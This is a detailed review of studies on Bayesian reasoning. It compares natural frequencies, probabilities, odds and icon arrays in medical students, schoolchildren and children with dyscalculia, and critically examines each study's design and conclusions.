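Hoffrage and colleagues gave 64 advanced medical students in Berlin four problems each, two in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. One problem had a mammogram whose result could be unclear, one had a test that could detect hepatitis A or B, one combined a mammogram with an ultrasound, and one had three tests for an unnamed disease. On average, the students solved 45% of the problems in natural frequencies and 7% of those in probabilities. This gap of 38 percentage points is slightly wider than the 30-point gap in Salzburg, where all the problems were simple.

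The wording of the ultrasound problem helps to explain why the added complexity hurt performance so little. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer. Eighty of these 100 have a positive mammogram, and 76 of those 80 also have a positive ultrasound. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of those 950 also have a positive ultrasound. The answer is 76 out of 76 + 38, or 67%. Participants have more numbers to ignore than with one test, but the calculation is still a single addition, because the researchers have already counted the women in each group who test positive on both tests.

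With probabilities, the solver needs three factors on each side:

Cancer and two positives: .01 × .80 × .95 = .0076

No cancer and two positives: .99 × .096 × .04 = .0038

This text also gives the ultrasound rates for all women with or without cancer, not just those with a positive mammogram, and it does not mention independence. The two versions therefore differ in content as well as notation.

In a second study, 78 other medical students first read a two-page sheet explaining the ordinary mammography problem with one test. One group learned to put probabilities into Bayes' formula. Another learned to translate probabilities into counts and draw a tree. A third learned to draw a tree from counts they already had. All of them then tried two of the complex problems and could still consult the sheet. The table also includes the students from the first study, who had no sheet.

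| What the sheet taught | Format of the new problems | Unclear mammogram | Mammogram and ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | Probabilities | 1% | 6% |
| Bayes' formula | Probabilities | 18% | 22% |
| Translating into counts | Probabilities | 40% | 40% |
| No sheet | Natural frequencies | 59% | 38% |
| Drawing a tree from counts | Natural frequencies | 73% | 81% |

Instruction on the simple problem carried over. The largest gain was on the ultrasound problem in natural frequencies, where success rose from 38% to 81%. Success rose less on the other problem, and the students' notes suggest this was because they found it easier to add a new level to the tree they had learned than to fit extra branches into an existing level.

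The group that scored 73% and 81% also had the easiest test problems, so its scores do not show that its lesson was the best. The fair comparison is between the two groups that had to solve problems in probabilities. Students taught translation did about twice as well as those taught the formula, but in groups of 25 and 27 that was 10 successful students against 5 or 6, and the difference could be chance.

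### Drawing the two-test tree

Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, gave 388 medical students in Regensburg two-test problems, one about breast cancer and one about HIV. In the first experiment, 5% solved the probability versions, compared with 36% for natural frequencies. A missing independence assumption cannot explain the low rate for probabilities, because the researchers told the students to assume that the tests were independent.

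Only 15% of the Regensburg students solved the problems from natural frequencies in text alone, however, well below the 38% in Berlin for a similar text. The Regensburg students were at all stages of their studies, and the researchers accepted an answer such as "76 out of 150" only if both numbers were exact. When the students saw a tree with the counts in it, 47% succeeded, whether or not they also had the text. Trees with probabilities on the branches barely helped.

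In the second experiment, 67% of students succeeded when they saw the full tree with the two relevant branches in colour. Among students who saw only those two branches, 47% succeeded, the same as with the uncoloured full tree. Removing the irrelevant numbers did not help, which suggests that they were not the main obstacle. Perhaps students needed to see the other branches to understand why these two were relevant.

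Among 123 medical students in Berlin, Binder found that adding a frequency tree to the text helped with problems involving two or three tests, where groups are nested several levels deep. It did not help with problems involving unclear test results or two diseases.

### When nobody has counted the second test

In Berlin and Regensburg, the text or the tree showed how many women tested positive twice. Schulz and colleagues left that number out. In their preregistered trial, 167 medical students and 162 psychology students each solved the virus problem in two formats, natural frequencies and odds, in random order. The natural frequency version gave the counts for a single test. The odds version gave the chance of infection as "10 to 990" and stated that a positive result increased it eightfold.

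| Question | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% correct | 21.6% correct |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% correct | 10.6% correct |

As the researchers had predicted, students did better with counts on the one-test problem and with odds on the two-test problem. With counts, the share who solved the problem fell from 36.2% for one test to 4.9% for two. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with counts, only 12 also solved the two-test problem. A third of the wrong answers to the two-test problem with counts repeated the student's answer for one test. With odds, 29 of the 71 students who solved the one-test problem also solved the two-test problem.

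Participants given the odds format got help that those given counts did not. The researchers had already divided the hit rate by the false-alarm rate and rounded the result to 8, and they accepted "640 to 990" as a final answer, though a patient would still have to understand that this means 39%. Earlier studies that asked participants to convert their answer into a probability sometimes found success rates of only about 10% for a single test.

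Readers may also mistakenly apply the phrase "increases eightfold" to the probability instead of the odds. They would then go from 1% to 8% after one test, which is nearly right, and to 64% after two, which is far too high. Some students answered "8/100" to the first question, but more got the 80 right and put the wrong number after it, such as 920.

The advantage of odds for two tests disappeared among students who had met similar problems before, and the advantage of counts for one test was not reliable among the psychology students. About 10% of all students solved the one-test problem only in odds, so teaching both methods could help some people whom counts do not help. But students found the likelihood ratios harder to understand. They also judged the same test to be more accurate when it was described with likelihood ratios, a drawback in a format meant for explaining test results.

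### The chance that two things are both true

Some questions ask only for a joint probability, such as the chance that a woman has breast cancer and tests positive. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, show why such figures matter with the case of Sally Clark, who was convicted of murdering her two infants. The court had heard that sudden infant death strikes 1 child in 8,543, and that the chance of two such deaths was therefore about 1 in 73 million. This multiplication assumes that the two deaths are independent. If a second death is 4.3 times as likely after a first, as later research suggests, the figure is about 1 in 17 million. That is still tiny, but a joint probability is only one part of Bayes' rule, and the court also needed to know how rarely a mother murders two infants.

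Stegmüller and colleagues asked 335 students in Bavaria for joint probabilities. In one problem, 200 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, 160 of these 200 test positive, and 980 of the other 9,800 also test positive. The number of women with both cancer and a positive test is therefore 160 out of 10,000. In the probability format, the answer is 2% × 80%, or 1.6%. The students saw either a text or one of four diagrams.

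The table shows what a solver has to do in each case. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer with counts divided by the odds with probabilities, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. A value below 1 means students did better with probabilities.

| Presentation | Steps with probabilities | Steps with counts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 table | Read 1.6% | Read 160 and 10,000 | 0.3 |
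| Net diagram | Read 1.6% | Read 160 and 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Tree | Multiply 2% by 80% | Read 160 and 10,000 | 2.9 |
| Double tree | Multiply 2% by 80% | Read 160 and 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Text | Multiply 2% by 80% | Pick out 160 and 10,000 | 0.3 |

For the four diagrams, people solved the problem more often in the format that required fewer steps. A table of probabilities already contains the answer as a single number. With a table of counts, the solver has to choose a second number to go with the 160, and someone who chooses 200 answers a different question. Two earlier studies that Stegmüller and colleagues cite found the same pattern for tables, with success rates of 96% for probabilities and 79% for counts in one, and 78% and 52% in the other.

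Fenwick and colleagues explain the advantage of probabilities by saying that the joint probability is already displayed, but this does not fit the text version, which gives only the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Based on the number of steps needed, students should do better with counts there, and in the raw percentages they did. Probabilities came out ahead only when the model accounted for differences between students and the order of the questions, so the result is a weak basis for any conclusion.

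The number of steps also didn't predict which questions were hard. To find the share of women with neither cancer nor a positive test, students given the probability text first had to subtract each of two figures from 100%, but students did about as well on this question as on the others. Most got either all four joint questions right or none. They had calculators, so those who got none right probably didn't know which calculation to do.

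### Where counts save work and where they add it

The two-test breast cancer problem from Regensburg can show how the calculation depends on the question asked. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. Eighty of them have a positive mammogram, and 76 of those also have a positive sonogram (an ultrasound image). Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 74 of those also have a positive sonogram.

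| What the solver wants to know | With a full tree of counts | With rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, given two positive tests | 76 out of 76 + 74 | Two products of three factors, then a division |
| Cancer, given a positive mammogram and a negative sonogram | 4 out of 4 + 876 | The same, after subtracting both sonogram rates from 100% |
| Cancer, given a positive sonogram alone | 76 + 19 out of 76 + 19 + 74 + 698 | The one-test formula |
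| Cancer and a positive mammogram | 80 out of 10,000 | 1% × 80% |
| Cancer, given two positive tests, in a group with a 2% base rate | A new tree | The same formula with one number changed |

Counts save the most work in the first two rows, where the answer uses only two end branches. In the third row, the women with a positive sonogram are spread over four branches, because the tree splits the sample by mammogram first. The counts on two of those branches, 19 and 698, are for women with a negative mammogram. The text the students read did not include these counts, so a reader without the tree would have to calculate them from the rates.

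## 2006 to 2021: what children can do with counts and with pictures

When the cases have already been counted, a base-rate problem requires adding two small whole numbers, which most children can do early in primary school. Adults who add well still often fail such problems. Studies of children can show how much schooling the task requires beyond addition, because young children know no formula for it and don't habitually turn counts into percentages.

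### Liars with red noses

Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Children Can Solve Bayesian Problems*, tested pupils from ordinary primary schools in Beijing. They knew of no earlier study of Bayesian reasoning in children. In one of their problems, 10 of every 100 people in a village will lie. Eight of these 10 have a red nose, and so do 9 of the 90 who don't lie. Pingping meets a group of villagers with red noses, and the pupils have to work out how many of them will lie. The answer is 8 out of 17, because the numbers are the same as in the Disease X problem.

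In two studies, 135 children read seven or ten such problems in natural frequencies. Another 30 children, ten from each grade, read the ten problems in the probability format. The average age was a little over 9½ in fourth grade, 10½ in fifth and 11½ in sixth. The adults were business students.

| | Natural frequencies, Study 1 | Natural frequencies, Study 2 | Both studies | Probability format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
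| Fourth grade | 17% | 19% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Fifth grade | 30% | 42% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Sixth grade | 70% | 48% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Adults | 75% | 77% | 76.1% | About half |

The children's zeros do not show how they would have done with probabilities they understood, because they could not read the notation. Chinese primary schools did not teach percentages until the middle of sixth grade, and the sixth-graders had not reached that lesson. Some children answered that a probability was 160%. The adults knew percentages, so their gain of roughly 25 percentage points is a better indication of the effect of the format itself.

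The averages also don't show the split between children who could do the task and those who could not. In Study 2, 11 of the 30 sixth-graders solved none of the ten problems, while 16 solved at least seven. Even among the fourth-graders, one child solved all ten.

The most common systematic mistake was to answer "10 out of 17". A child who gives this answer has the right denominator, the 17 people with red noses, but uses all 10 liars as the numerator instead of the 8 liars who have red noses. Zhu and Gigerenzer call this method pre-Bayes and suggest that it comes just before the correct one in a child's development. Five sixth-graders used it on eight of the ten problems. The method gives a nearly correct answer only when the hit rate is high. In a problem about overweight children and their mothers, where the hit rate is 30%, it gives 10 out of 21 instead of 3 out of 21. The suggestion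 that pre-Bayes is a developmental stage rests on comparing different children in different grades, since nobody followed the same children over time.

No child used joint occurrence, which would give "8 out of 100" here and was the most common wrong method among the Salzburg students.

### Choosing without calculating

Younger children can make some judgements of this kind if they don't have to give a number. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) describes a task that Girotto and Gonzalez gave to 5-year-olds in 2008. A box holds four round red chips, one square red chip and three square green chips. The child has to guess the colour of a chip that the experimenter is about to draw blindly. Red is the better guess, because five of the eight chips are red. The experimenter then draws a chip, feels it in a closed hand, and says that it is square. Green is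 now the better guess, because three of the four square chips are green. Five-year-olds switched to green, and so did Mayan adults who had never learned to read.

The task shows that children revise a guess when they learn something new, but it is weaker evidence that they take the base rate into account. All the green chips are square and only one in five red chips is, so a child who ignored the base rate and considered only these proportions would also say green.

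Girotto and Pighin use the task to argue against the idea that the mind evolved to handle frequencies. The children reasoned about the contents of a box without having watched any draws from it. Young children did badly when researchers asked them to predict each of a series of draws from such a box. The same argument applies to icon arrays, because a child who counts figures in an array is also looking at a finished collection. Success with arrays therefore shows that children can count the right group, but not that they learn well from a sequence of events.

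Children under 5 find even simple choices between chances difficult. Girotto and Fontanari (2016), in *Young children do not succeed in choice tasks that imply evaluating chances*, tested 3- to 5-year-olds and found that only the 5-year-olds chose well when the choice depended on chance. Placì, Pighin and colleagues (2026), in *The development of probabilistic reasoning during early childhood*, found that most 5-year-olds picked the urn with the higher proportion of the balls they wanted, while many 3- and 4-year-olds picked the urn with more of those balls.

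Pictures help some children compare proportions. Ruggeri, Vagharchakian and Xu (2018), in *Icon arrays help younger children's proportional reasoning*, asked children and adults which of two sets of tokens gave the better chance of drawing a gold one. Seven-year-olds did better with icon arrays than with written numbers, while ten-year-olds and adults did equally well with either format.

But countable pictures can also mislead children. Hurst and Cordes (2018) found that 5- and 6-year-olds often judged a proportion by the number of pieces, so they might think 4 out of 9 is more than 3 out of 5 because 4 is more than 3. They made this mistake less after working with pictures that had no separate pieces to count. In *How many apples make a quarter* (2020), children who knew little about fractions did better than chance only when the amounts were continuous.

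These findings are consistent with the success of icon arrays in base-rate problems, because in those problems the child reports two counts and doesn't have to judge the size of the proportion. So a child who correctly writes "4 out of 16" may not know whether that is more or less than 3 out of 8.

### Seven-year-olds at the school of magic

Gigerenzer and colleagues used icon arrays to test children who were still learning to work with written numbers. They call an answer a Bayesian intuition if it is exactly right and comes from someone who has never studied probability or Bayes' rule.

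Study 1 took place in public primary schools in Berlin, with 91 second-graders and 85 fourth-graders, aged 7½ and 9½ on average. Each child received a booklet in which Count von Count, the *Sesame Street* character, had mixed up his numbers and needed help with six problems. In one of them, the wand problem, 4 of the 5 students with a wand and 12 of the 15 without one have a magic hat. The children were asked how many of the students with a hat have a wand, and only the exact answer "4 out of 16" counted as correct.

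The researchers randomly assigned the children to read the natural-frequency text either alone or with an icon array. Study 2 repeated the experiment with another group of Berlin children, 34 second-graders and 32 fourth-graders. In the table, "about" marks percentages calculated from the ratios that Gigerenzer and colleagues report.

| | Text and icon array | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second grade, Study 1 | 22% | About 11% |
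| Second grade, Study 2 | 32% | 3% |
| Fourth grade, Study 1 | 61% | About 44% |
| Fourth grade, Study 2 | 54% | About 14% |

Scores were fairly stable from one study to the next with arrays, but not with text alone. Fourth-graders who read the same problems without an array solved 44% of them in one study and 14% in the other, so the array added 17 percentage points in one and 40 in the other. Study 2 had only around 16 children per group, so chance or differences between schools could explain much of the swing. The results better support the claim that fourth-graders solve more than half of these problems with an array than any estimate of how much the array contributes.

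Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that the advantage of arrays would shrink as children got older and better at reading numbers. They find support for this in the ratios, since in the two studies together second-graders solved about 2.5 times as many problems with arrays as without, and fourth-graders 1.7 times as many. But the advantage grew in percentage points, from about 15 in second grade (25% against 10%) to 25 in fourth grade (59% against 34%), so whether the prediction held depends on the measure used.

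In these two studies the array always came with the text, so they can't show that the children managed without the written numbers. A child could have taken the 4 and the 12 from the text and used the picture to check which groups those numbers referred to. The researchers removed the numbers from the text only in their study of children with dyscalculia.

The success was also uneven. Of the 62 second-graders given arrays, 18 solved none of the six problems, and no child solved more than four. Of the 63 given only text, 42 solved none.

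### Four wrong answers to the wand problem

Some wrong answers followed a rule. The table shows how often each rule occurred across all six problems and what answer it gives to the wand problem.

| Rule | Answer | Second grade, array | Second grade, text | Fourth grade, array | Fourth grade, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 4 out of 5 | 16% | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Denominator error | 4 out of 12 | 11% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
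| Base rate | 5 out of 20 | 5% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Evidence rate | 16 out of 20 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 7% |

(Gigerenzer and colleagues assign these figures to Study 2, but they analysed 546 answers from second-graders, which is six from each of the 91 children in Study 1.)

The most common mistake, reporting the hit rate, is also common among adults. In the denominator error, the child finds both relevant groups but compares one with the other, when the question asks for a share of the whole. There are 4 students with a hat and a wand for every 12 with a hat and no wand, so "4 to 12" would be correct if the question asked for odds. Second-graders made this error slightly more often with arrays, perhaps because the picture shows the two groups of hat-wearers separately.

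Together with the correct answers, the four rules cover 81% of fourth-graders' answers but only 57% of second-graders'. The other 43% of second-graders' answers showed no clear pattern, though a few were probably miscounts. If the researchers had accepted a second number that was off by one, the success rate with arrays would have risen by 7 percentage points in second grade and 5 in fourth.

### A hat that tells nothing about the wand

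The wand problem is an odd test of Bayesian reasoning because the hat provides no evidence, so the correct answer is the same proportion as the base rate. This did not inflate the children's scores, because repeating the base rate as "5 out of 20" counted as wrong.

It matters more for an easier question that the children answered first. The researchers asked whether more of the students with a hat have a wand or lack one, and whether a single student with a hat is likely to have a wand. A child who forgets about the hats and remembers that few students have wands will answer both correctly. The same shortcut works in nearly all the other problems.

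| Problem | Base rate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wands among students with a hat | 5 out of 20 (25%) | 4 out of 16 (25%) |
| Firemen among villagers with a moustache | 5 out of 30 (17%) | 4 out of 19 (21%) |
| Princesses among fairy creatures with a crown | 2 out of 10 (20%) | 1 out of 3 (33%) |
| Glasses among pupils with dark hair | 10 out of 25 (40%) | 5 out of 8 (63%) |
| Round cookies among chocolate ones | 3 out of 15 (20%) | 3 out of 8 (38%) |
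| Broken sticks among red chalk | 5 out of 15 (33%) | 4 out of 10 (40%) |

The clue turns a minority into a majority only in the problem about glasses. A child who always went by the base rate would therefore get five of the six easier questions right, or 83%. Second-graders in Study 1 were right 78% of the time when the question was about a group and 65.5% when it was about one person, so they could have reached these scores without using the clue. Fourth-graders were right about 90% of the time. In some fourth-grade groups the typical child got all six right, which isn't possible using the base rate alone.

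The exact answers are better evidence, because none of the four wrong rules produces the correct pair of numbers in any of the six problems.

### Guessing, and the example solved aloud

Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated how many exact answers the children could have guessed. If a child writes any two different whole numbers up to 30, the smaller one first, there are 435 possible answers, so one or two of the 750 answers that second-graders gave in the two studies would be right by luck. If the child uses only the five numbers in the text, singly or added in pairs, there are 15 candidates for each blank and 105 possible answers, so about seven of the 750 would be right. The second-graders got 130 right. Fourth-graders got 329 of 702 right, where the second calculation also predicts about seven.

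This rules out blind guessing, but the children had some guidance. Before they began, the experimenter read an example problem aloud, gave the answer and briefly explained it. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that 7-year-olds would not have understood the task without this, and that the experimenter did not explain any general principle.

A child could still have learned from the example that the answer is always one group of figures out of two groups together. A child who then chose the two groups in the array at random would be right about 14% of the time, partly because in three of the six problems a wrong pair of groups happens to give the right numbers. Second-graders with arrays were right 25% of the time, a much smaller lead over chance than 130 against seven. But a child guessing this way would almost never get four of the six problems right, and 10 of the 62 children did. At least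 some 7-year-olds had therefore understood which figures to count. The fourth-graders' 59% is far above any of these benchmarks.

The example probably does not explain why children did better with arrays than with text, since both groups heard one. But "never taught" slightly overstates how untrained they were, because they had seen one problem solved minutes earlier.

### Older children without pictures

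In Study 4, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave older children in Osnabrück, Germany, eight of the ten Beijing problems as text alone, some slightly changed. The 59 fifth-graders, 56 sixth-graders and 53 seventh-graders were on average a few months past 11, 12 and 13, respectively. They worked during an ordinary 45-minute mathematics lesson and received chocolate for taking part.

Fifth-graders solved 35% of the problems, sixth-graders 44% and seventh-graders 63%. As in Beijing, many children solved either most of the problems or none. In fifth grade, 18 children solved none and 19 solved more than half. In seventh grade, the most common score was eight out of eight. Gigerenzer and colleagues read this as a sign that children grasp the solution in a single insight. But a child who consistently uses any one method, right or wrong, will also tend to score very high or very low.

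The researchers also tested whether children understood how groups overlap. The last problem was about a package of 100 cookies, 20 salty and 80 sweet. Fourteen of the salty cookies and 24 of the sweet ones are round. The children first judged six statements, such as "All round cookies are salty" and "Most of the salty cookies are round", and then gave the number of round cookies that are salty (14 out of 38). In each grade, children who judged all six statements correctly solved 20 to 30 percentage points more of the problems than the others.

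Both the nested sets account and the computational form of the ecological account predict this, since on either view a solver has to pick out the right groups. General ability may also explain it. Children's last mathematics grade accounted for about a quarter of the differences in their performance, which is a lot for a task that needs only one addition.

The seventh-graders' 63% is much higher than the 24% that McDowell and Jacobs estimated for adults from the general public, but this does not mean that 13-year-olds reason better than adults. The children had eight similar problems, while the adult estimate is for one. The children's question also ended in "___ out of ___", and their teachers and the researchers had encouraged them to work carefully and write down every calculation. The children may also have benefited from knowing less, because they were less likely than the Regensburg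 students to turn the counts into percentages.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that schools start with icon arrays in second to fourth grade, then teach natural frequencies, and introduce probabilities last. Their own studies taught children nothing beyond the one example, so they support this order only indirectly. The evidence for older pupils is more direct. In a study by Binder and colleagues, about 10% of 11th-graders solved base-rate problems in the usual probability notation and about 51% solved them with frequency trees, although the trees were new to them. Bavaria's education ministry responded by adding natural frequencies to the mathematics curriculum in 2018.

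### The Italian children

Pighin, Girotto and Tentori (2017), in *Children's quantitative Bayesian inferences from natural frequencies and number of chances*, gave Italian children five of the Beijing problems in natural frequencies. Only a tiny minority answered correctly. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, 75% of these fourth- to sixth-graders solved none of the problems. In Beijing, 42% of children in the same grades (57 of 135) had solved none.

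The Osnabrück results count against one tentative explanation, that East Asian children are better at mathematics than Western ones. Of the problems they attempted, German fifth-graders solved 38% and sixth-graders 45%, compared with 39% and 53.5% in Beijing. The German children were about eight months older than Chinese children in the same grade, so the gap would probably be somewhat larger at equal ages, but a difference of that size would not explain why most Italian children solved nothing. Mathematics could still be part of the answer if the Italian classes happened to be weak in it, because success in Osnabrück closely followed children's school grades.

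The example solved aloud cannot explain the difference from Beijing, because the children in Beijing were only told to solve the problems and show how they got their answers. Wording is a more plausible cause. Adults did far better when Sirota and colleagues rewrote the text but kept the same counts, so a translation that made the groups slightly harder to follow could have lowered the Italian children's performance considerably. This is a guess until someone compares the texts directly, and Gigerenzer and colleagues treat the discrepancy as an open question.

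In a second experiment, Pighin and colleagues found that the children's accuracy depended on the type of question and that natural frequencies had no advantage over numbers of chances. Asking for the two numbers together or one at a time made no difference in the Osnabrück study, where children solved 3.7 of the eight problems with one form and 3.8 with the other. The two findings are compatible, since splitting a question in two changes less than asking a different kind of question.

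Adults in the Italian study solved 27% of the problems. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that the fifth-graders they studied did better, but 27% is close to the pooled estimate for the general public. Girotto and Pighin also describe studies in which almost all the pregnant women, many with a high-school education or less, failed problems about realistic prenatal tests even with natural frequencies. Compared with these results, the Italian scores are ordinary, and it is the high scores in Beijing and Osnabrück that need explaining.

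## 2021 onward: children with dyscalculia, and whether the reasoning needs written numbers

The Berlin children who saw an icon array still had the counts in numerals in the text beside it. In a further study, Gigerenzer and colleagues removed the numerals and tested this version with children with dyscalculia, who have particular trouble with numbers.

These children had dyscalculia, a learning disorder that impairs number and arithmetic skills and that neither low intelligence nor poor teaching can explain. Renkert, de Hollander and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Dyscalculia* that it affects 3–6% of people, about as many as dyslexia.

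### Two explanations of dyscalculia

Most people can see roughly which of two crowds is bigger without counting. Some researchers think dyscalculia begins with a weakness in this sense of quantity, so a child never forms a clear idea of how much "seven" is. Others think the child perceives quantities normally but has trouble connecting the numeral 7 to the quantity it stands for, a problem they call an access deficit. If the second group is right, an icon array should help a great deal, because it shows the quantities directly.

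Decarli, Sella and colleagues (2023), in *Severe Developmental Dyscalculia Is Characterized by Core Deficits*, tested both ideas on children being assessed for learning disabilities at an Italian clinic. They compared 58 children whose number skills were in about the lowest 3% for their age with 42 children from the same clinic who had normal number skills and were similar in age and IQ.

| Task | Children with dyscalculia | Comparison group |
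|---|---|---|
| Choose the larger of two digits | 0.99 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Place a number on a line from 0 to 1,000 | Off by 96 | Off by 67 |
| Judge whether two sets of dots, seen one after the other, are equal (4 to 7 dots) | 63% correct | 72% correct |
| The same with 1 to 3 dots | 88% correct | 91% correct |
| Difference needed to tell two sets of dots apart, seen together | About 27% | About 24% |

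The children with dyscalculia did worse with numerals throughout. With dots, they were less accurate only when the sets were larger and they had to remember one set while waiting for the next. Decarli and colleagues conclude that the sense of quantity is impaired too, and suggest that the task with a delay is more sensitive. Poor memory could also explain the result. They tried to rule this out by choosing a comparison group with similar visual memory, but that group still scored somewhat higher on the memory test (110 against 101), and their statistical analysis was inconclusive about whether the difference was real. Speed and accuracy with digits correctly classified 73% of the children, and adding accuracy with the larger sets of dots did not improve the classification.

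Renkert and colleagues separated perception from memory more directly. They showed two clouds of coins, 6 to 9 seconds apart, to 33 people with dyscalculia, aged 15 to 23, and 33 people without it, and asked which cloud had more coins. Participants had to remember only the first cloud, so the researchers could attribute any extra imprecision about it to memory. The people with dyscalculia remembered the first cloud less precisely than the others did, but they perceived quantities no worse.

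This is evidence against a weak sense of quantity at that age, but it does not test the access deficit because the task contained no numerals. Renkert and colleagues point out that studies reporting a weak sense of quantity mostly tested younger children, so the disorder may change as people grow up. Researchers also define dyscalculia differently. Some studies include any child in the lowest 15% for mathematics, and others use cutoffs as high as 35%. Evidence for trouble with numerals is the most consistent, while evidence on quantity remains mixed.

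### The wand problem without numerals

Study 3 by Gigerenzer and colleagues included 37 children with a diagnosis of dyscalculia, 29 girls and 8 boys, from second to sixth grade. An experimenter tested each child individually in a quiet room. The children heard the same kind of example solved aloud as the children in the Berlin schools, then worked on the same six problems.

Twenty children received icon arrays and a text without numerals. In the wand problem, the text said only that some students have a wand, some of these also have a hat, and some students without a wand have a hat. The icon array showed the 20 students with their wands and hats. The other 17 children read natural frequencies in a shortened form: 4 students have a wand and a hat, 1 has only a wand, 12 have only a hat, and 3 have neither. They also saw 20 figures, but without hats or wands.

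Each child then judged whether more of the students with hats have a wand or lack one. Next, they used a green pencil to circle every student with a hat and a red pencil to cross out every student with both a hat and a wand. Finally, they said how many of the students with hats have a wand, in the form "___ out of ___".

| | Icon array, no numerals | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly which was more common | 92% | Slightly above 50% |
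| Marked the right figures | 77% | 30% |
| Gave the exact answer | 50% | 20% |

Teachers and therapists had expected the children to solve none of the problems. With arrays, 19 of the 20 children solved at least one and three solved all six, so the success was not limited to a few unusual children. But because the sample was small and scores varied widely, the average share solved by children like them could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

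### Green circles and red crosses

The marking task makes the 50% hard to interpret because its instructions identified both groups needed for the answer. A child who followed the instructions in the wand problem ended up with 16 green circles and 4 red crosses, and the correct answer was "4 out of 16". In other studies, choosing these groups was the hardest part of the problem. Here the child only had to count the marks and put the two numbers in the right places.

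The children marked the right figures in 77% of the problems but solved only 50%, so in at least 27% of the problems they marked the right figures and still gave a wrong answer. Counting errors explain some of this, since accepting answers that were off by one would have raised the success rate to 58%. In the remaining cases, the children may not have understood how the marks related to the question.

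Both groups did the marking task, so it can't explain why the children did better with arrays. The arrays seem to have helped by getting more children to mark the right figures. In each group, there were about two-thirds as many correct answers as correct markings (50% against 77% with arrays, and 20% against 30% without), so children who marked the right figures probably had about the same chance of solving the problem in either group. This is only a likely reading, because the published averages don't show whether the same children succeeded at both steps.

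Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the poor marking with natural frequencies to the numerals. That fits the access deficit, because a child had to turn "12" into 12 marked figures. But the child also had to realise that the 4 students with a wand and a hat also count as students with hats, and so circle 16 figures instead of 12. An array shows this overlap directly, so the children who read the text may have struggled with the overlap as well as with the numerals. Giving some children the completed array with the numerals left in the text would have shown how much the numerals mattered.

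The children with arrays still had to answer with a pair of numbers. Gigerenzer and colleagues take the children's success as a sign that they could turn a quantity into a number, and that their difficulty lies in turning a number into a quantity. But counting makes it easy to turn a quantity into a number, because someone who counts aloud to sixteen has already said the number.

### Other children and other tests

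Gigerenzer and colleagues write that the children with dyscalculia came close to the level of other children of the same average age. Their comparison is with fourth-graders in the Berlin schools, who solved 59% of the problems with arrays, but the two groups did different tasks. The fourth-graders had no pencils and no instructions to mark anything, their text contained numerals, and they worked in small groups instead of alone with an experimenter. Nobody gave the easier version to children without dyscalculia, who might have solved far more than 59% with it. The study shows that children with dyscalculia can solve these problems with support, but not that they do about as well as other children.

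It is also uncertain how many of the children had dyscalculia. After the problems, each child took a test of estimating quantities. Only about half scored low enough to support the diagnosis, with the cutoff set at two standard deviations below the average for their grade. Some diagnoses may have been wrong. But the test measured only the sense of quantity, and a child whose difficulty is with numerals should pass it, so the result is also roughly what one would expect if only some children with dyscalculia have a weak sense of quantity.

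The two halves did equally well on the base-rate problems. If this holds in a larger sample, it would be the study's most informative result, because it would mean that children with a measurably weak sense of quantity can use icon arrays as well as the others can. But the array group included only about ten such children, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

The researchers also report that IQ correlated more strongly with success on natural frequencies (.57) than on arrays (.36), and suggest that arrays even out differences between children. In groups of 17 and 20, correlations can easily differ by that much by chance.

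### Whether the result rules out a genetic cause

Gigerenzer and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the origin of dyscalculia. They argue that if genes or harm before birth caused the disorder, the children should have done badly with icon arrays too. Their argument relies on a theory that distinguishes two forms of dyscalculia. In the "pure" form, genes or events in the womb weaken the understanding of quantity itself. In the other, which may result from dyslexia, the child understands quantities but has trouble with symbols. Only one of the 37 children had been diagnosed with dyslexia, so according to this theory most of them should have had the pure form and struggled with the arrays.

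Solving the problems probably doesn't require a good sense of quantity. If it did, the result would count against the theory. The sense of quantity that researchers measure with dots is a quick impression of how many there are, and a child can count 16 figures exactly by pointing at each in turn, without any such impression. Decarli and colleagues found that children with dyscalculia were slower to compare even sets of one to three dots, but slowness matters little when the figures stay on the page.

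Even clear evidence that these children have a normal sense of quantity would not show whether their difficulty is genetic. A gene could just as well affect the link between numerals and quantities, and the children would still succeed with arrays and fail with text. Study 3 collected evidence only on what the children find hard, not on what caused the difficulty.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also object that genetic theories imply that little can be done to help, but genetic conditions can be treatable. Phenylketonuria, one of the conditions they link to dyscalculia, is genetic, and a special diet from birth prevents most of the harm. Their practical point does not depend on the argument about causes, because a teacher can use icon arrays whatever the cause of a child's difficulty.

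### Learning from cases instead of text

An icon array shows all at once the cases that someone else has collected. People can also reason without written numbers by seeing cases one at a time. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, argue that the difference between learning from such experience and learning from a description explains much of the conflict over whether people are good at statistics. They apply the same explanation to the reversal around 1970, when psychologists stopped calling people cautious Bayesians and began to say that they were not Bayesians at all.

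The methods changed at that time. In the 1974 article that made Tversky and Kahneman's research famous, all but two of more than a dozen errors came from tasks that described the situation in words. According to an Association for Psychological Science article on Lejarraga and Hertwig's analysis of more than 600 experiments, people in the earlier experiments could usually practise, see information in sequence and adjust their answers after feedback.

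Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the reversal similarly. They compare the urn experiments to natural sampling, whereas the later word problems required calculating with probabilities.

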